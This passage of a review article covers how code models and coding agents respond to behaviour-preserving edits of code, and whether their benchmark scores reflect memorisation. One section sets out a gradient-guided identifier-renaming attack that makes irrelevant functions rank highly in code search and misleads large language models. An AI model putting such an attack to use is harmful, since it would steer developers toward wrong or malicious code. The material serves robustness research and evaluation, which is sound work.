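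Recent papers don't always test current models either. *HEJ-Robust* (May 2026), a program-repair benchmark, found that renaming local variables cut success rates by 50.5% to 57.31%, while swapping loops reduced them moderately. The models it compares include older ones such as CodeT5 and PLBART.

### Renamings that carry over to larger models

The strongest evidence that large models share the weakness comes from code search. A code search engine usually turns the query and each piece of code into vectors, then ranks the code by how similar its vector is to the query's. In August 2026, *Vulnerable Code Search* described an attack that renames the identifiers in an irrelevant function until the function ranks high for a chosen query.

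The attacker needs full access only to a small model, such as CodeT5+. For each piece of a name, the attack estimates how much a replacement would raise the similarity:

influence = (e′ − e) · g

Here, e and e′ are the model's vectors for the old and new pieces, and g is the gradient of the similarity, summed over every occurrence of the old piece in that identifier. The attack also favours pieces that resemble words in the query. It keeps the naming style, so a name with an underscore gets a replacement with at least one underscore.

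For the query "fastest way to load data", the attack renamed a function from "write_fits" to "load_fast" and changed its variables to match. The function's similarity to the query rose from 0.26 to 0.68 on CodeT5+. On Nomic-embed-code, a model about 60 times larger that was not used to choose the names, it rose from 0.02 to 0.47.

In the main test, the researchers attacked 10% of the irrelevant snippets for each query. The mean reciprocal rank of the right answer fell from 0.830 to 0.060 on Nomic-embed-code and from 0.871 to 0.095 on Voyage-code-3, a closed commercial model. This setting is extreme because every attacked snippet targets the same query. In a more realistic test, 20 queries shared a collection of 500 snippets, with one attacked snippet aimed at each query. Nomic-embed-code's score fell less, from 0.812 to 0.668, and the right answer stayed in the top five for 95% of the queries.

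The same renamings also misled general language models. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to pick the function that matched a detailed description, and the researchers replaced two of the wrong candidates with renamed versions. Averaged over five programming languages, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 77.0% and Gemini's from 95.0% to 78.0%.

Without the rule that preserves naming style and keeps names natural-looking, accuracy fell only to 90.4% for GPT-5.4-mini and 91.4% for Gemini, although the search models were just as easy to mislead. In Du and colleagues' 2023 comparison, however, random names worked better than ALERT's natural ones against every small model. Large language models may be misled by names that look deliberate but not by obvious nonsense.

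Believing such a name is somewhat reasonable. A programmer skimming search results might also open a function that is named "load_fast" but writes a file. However, the language-model test included detailed descriptions and the functions' code, so the models had the information they needed to reject the name.

The study also shows that testing a defence on old adversarial examples can badly overstate how well it works. Fine-tuning CodeT5+ on both ordinary and attacked code cut the average rise in similarity from 0.399 to 0.040 on examples prepared beforehand. When the researchers attacked the fine-tuned model directly, the rise was 0.347.

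### Coding agents on rewritten repositories

A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that runs the model's commands and returns the results. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, with Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B. (This August 2026 study was earlier titled *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*.) The agents had to fix 54 reported problems in real projects, taken from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified (28) and SWE-bench Pro (26). A fix counts if it passes the project's tests.

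"Programmable distribution" means that a program randomly generates equivalent versions of a repository, using settings the researchers choose. For each version, it picks three of 14 edits, then the files and places to change. One edit renames local variables. The others restructure statements or insert code, including dead methods and strings that contain words from the bug report and so turn up when the agent searches for those words. The files that need fixing are always among those the program may edit. Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 edited versions.

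The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of two scaffolds, four models and two benchmarks. The average drop over all 16 was about two percentage points. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. No model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent but 5.5 in OpenCode.

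The 95% confidence interval for the drop excluded zero in six of the 16 combinations. If the edits had no effect, chance should produce about one such interval. But Mahmud and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the runs and keeping the tasks fixed, so they measure only how much the results would vary if the same agents tried the same tasks again, and can't be used to predict results on other tasks. For a single task, 20 runs on each side are enough to reliably detect only a change of about 25 points or more. Of 432 single-task comparisons, 14 had intervals that excluded zero, and some of those were improvements.

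Mahmud and colleagues also call their results "lower bounds", but for a different reason. Their figures measure average-case robustness, and an attacker who searched for the worst version could only make the drop larger. The true average drop could still be smaller than the measured one, and an interval that includes zero is compatible with no drop at all.

Mahmud and colleagues used the original version of the benchmark, which adds some uncertainty to their results. In October 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of that version's 731 tasks, partly because a task's tests could reject a correct solution or accept an incorrect one. A faulty test applies to both the original and edited repositories, so it would mainly add noise or hide a difference between them.

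The agents often compensated by doing more work. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost 4.0% to 22.9% more on the edited code. One agent, using MiniMax, found in the project's history that the latest commit had introduced the odd code, and reverted that commit. Running tests didn't always help. An agent using Kimi saw a test fail, wrongly attributed the failure to a harmless string that the edits had split in two, and submitted its incorrect fix.

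### Larger changes and larger drops

Agents' success rates fall much further when an edit scatters information across a project. For *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (May 2026) rerouted imports through chains of four files, moved constants into separate data files, and renamed the file that needed fixing while placing similar fakes nearby. The average success rate of eight models on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.80% to 49.78%. GPT-5 went from 65.0% to 49.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 75.2% to 63.2%. The agents opened 13.24 files on average, up from 4.77. These edits preserve behaviour, but they would also slow down a human programmer, so the drop doesn't show that the models misunderstood code they could otherwise read.

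Zhu and colleagues used more natural refactorings, taken from real projects, and excluded changes that affect only names. In their October 2026 tests, these refactorings lowered the average success rate at finding security flaws from 32.8% to 20.4% across six combinations of model and scaffold. The models included GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Some edits helped, such as one that raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 16.7% to 26.7%, but another reduced it to zero.

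Zhu and colleagues then told GPT-5.6 Sol which kind of edit they had applied. Its success rate rose by 25.9 points on the synthetic edits but by only 3.5 on the natural ones. With four times the usual budget, it still scored 19.8 points lower than on the original code. A synthetic edit such as dead code is easy to undo once the agent knows to look for it. A natural edit such as moving repeated statements into a new function leaves nothing that looks wrong, and the agent has to connect code that used to be in one place and is now in two.

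For agents that fix bugs, renaming appears to matter more than restructuring. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (September 2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues changed SWE-bench Verified in four ways and tested each change separately with mini-SWE-agent. Their renaming covers files, modules and code, so "QuerySet" in the web framework Django might become "LedgerSuite".

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
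|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded bug report | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Renaming | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Definitions in a different order | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Rewritten code near the fix | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

The comparison favours renaming, because names were changed throughout the repository, while the two structural changes affected only the files or code that needed fixing. The new names can also be misleading. For example, "ledger" suggests accounting. A fairer test would rename and restructure the same lines.

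None of these studies gave the same model the same edited code both with and without the ability to run it. Testing may partly explain the small drops that Mahmud and colleagues found, but mild edits or strong models could explain them equally well.

### Surface form or memorised benchmarks?

A drop in a model's score on edited code has two competing explanations. The model may rely on names and familiar patterns instead of working out what the code does. Or it may have seen the benchmark in training, and the edit makes the memorised code harder to recognise. The difference matters when choosing a tool. A model that relies on names and familiar patterns will also do worse on a company's own oddly written code. If the model had memorised the benchmark, its original score was too high, and the edited score better indicates how it will perform on code it has never seen.

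Chen and colleagues found signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Verified. They showed models a bug report piece by piece, without the repository, and people checked whether the answers contained details that the model hadn't been given. Every model they tested gave such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The larger figure includes cases where the model named the right file, which a model that knows Django well might do without having seen the fix.

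Other checks give mixed results. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of contamination. But when *SWE Atlas* compared successful solutions with reference solutions on different tasks, it found no sign of word-for-word copying. *E2E-SWE* (2026) measured how many 12-token sequences in a model's code also appear in the original project, and found the strongest signs of memorisation in Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. A model can also remember where a bug is without reproducing the fix.

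GPT-5.2's results on the short Python functions suggest memorisation. Spiess and colleagues also tested the models on the unchanged functions with ten new inputs for each. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.12% to 79.61%, almost as much as on edited code, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed above 99%. The names hadn't changed, so reliance on them can't explain the drop, but memorisation can, because the benchmark doesn't contain the answers for the new inputs. This explanation isn't certain, because GPT-5.2 ran with default settings and the longer prompt also lowered its score.

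The two explanations can both be true. *When Names Disappear* (2025) gave models new inputs and counted how often they answered with the benchmark's old output. After renaming, this happened far less, and often not at all. The names seem to have cued the models to recall memorised answers.

The most direct test uses tasks too new for the model to have seen. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 17.27% both with and without all four changes. They take this as evidence that the changes don't make the tasks harder in themselves. But 17.27% is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the changes reduced the number of tasks the model solved by 24%. The same reduction here would be four or five tasks, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

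A better experiment would use three sets of tasks of similar difficulty: old tasks from well-known projects, new tasks from the same projects, and new tasks from new projects. Each agent would attempt every task in its original and edited forms. If the agent relies on surface form, editing should lower its success rate by a similar amount in all three sets. If it has memorised particular fixes, its success rate should fall only on the old tasks. If its success rate falls on both sets from well-known projects but not on the new projects, that would suggest the agent is familiar with the well-known projects but hasn't memorised the fixes.

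If success rates are near 50%, the experiment would need about 3,100 independent runs on each of the two sets of tasks in each form. That would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between the two sets' drops in success rate.
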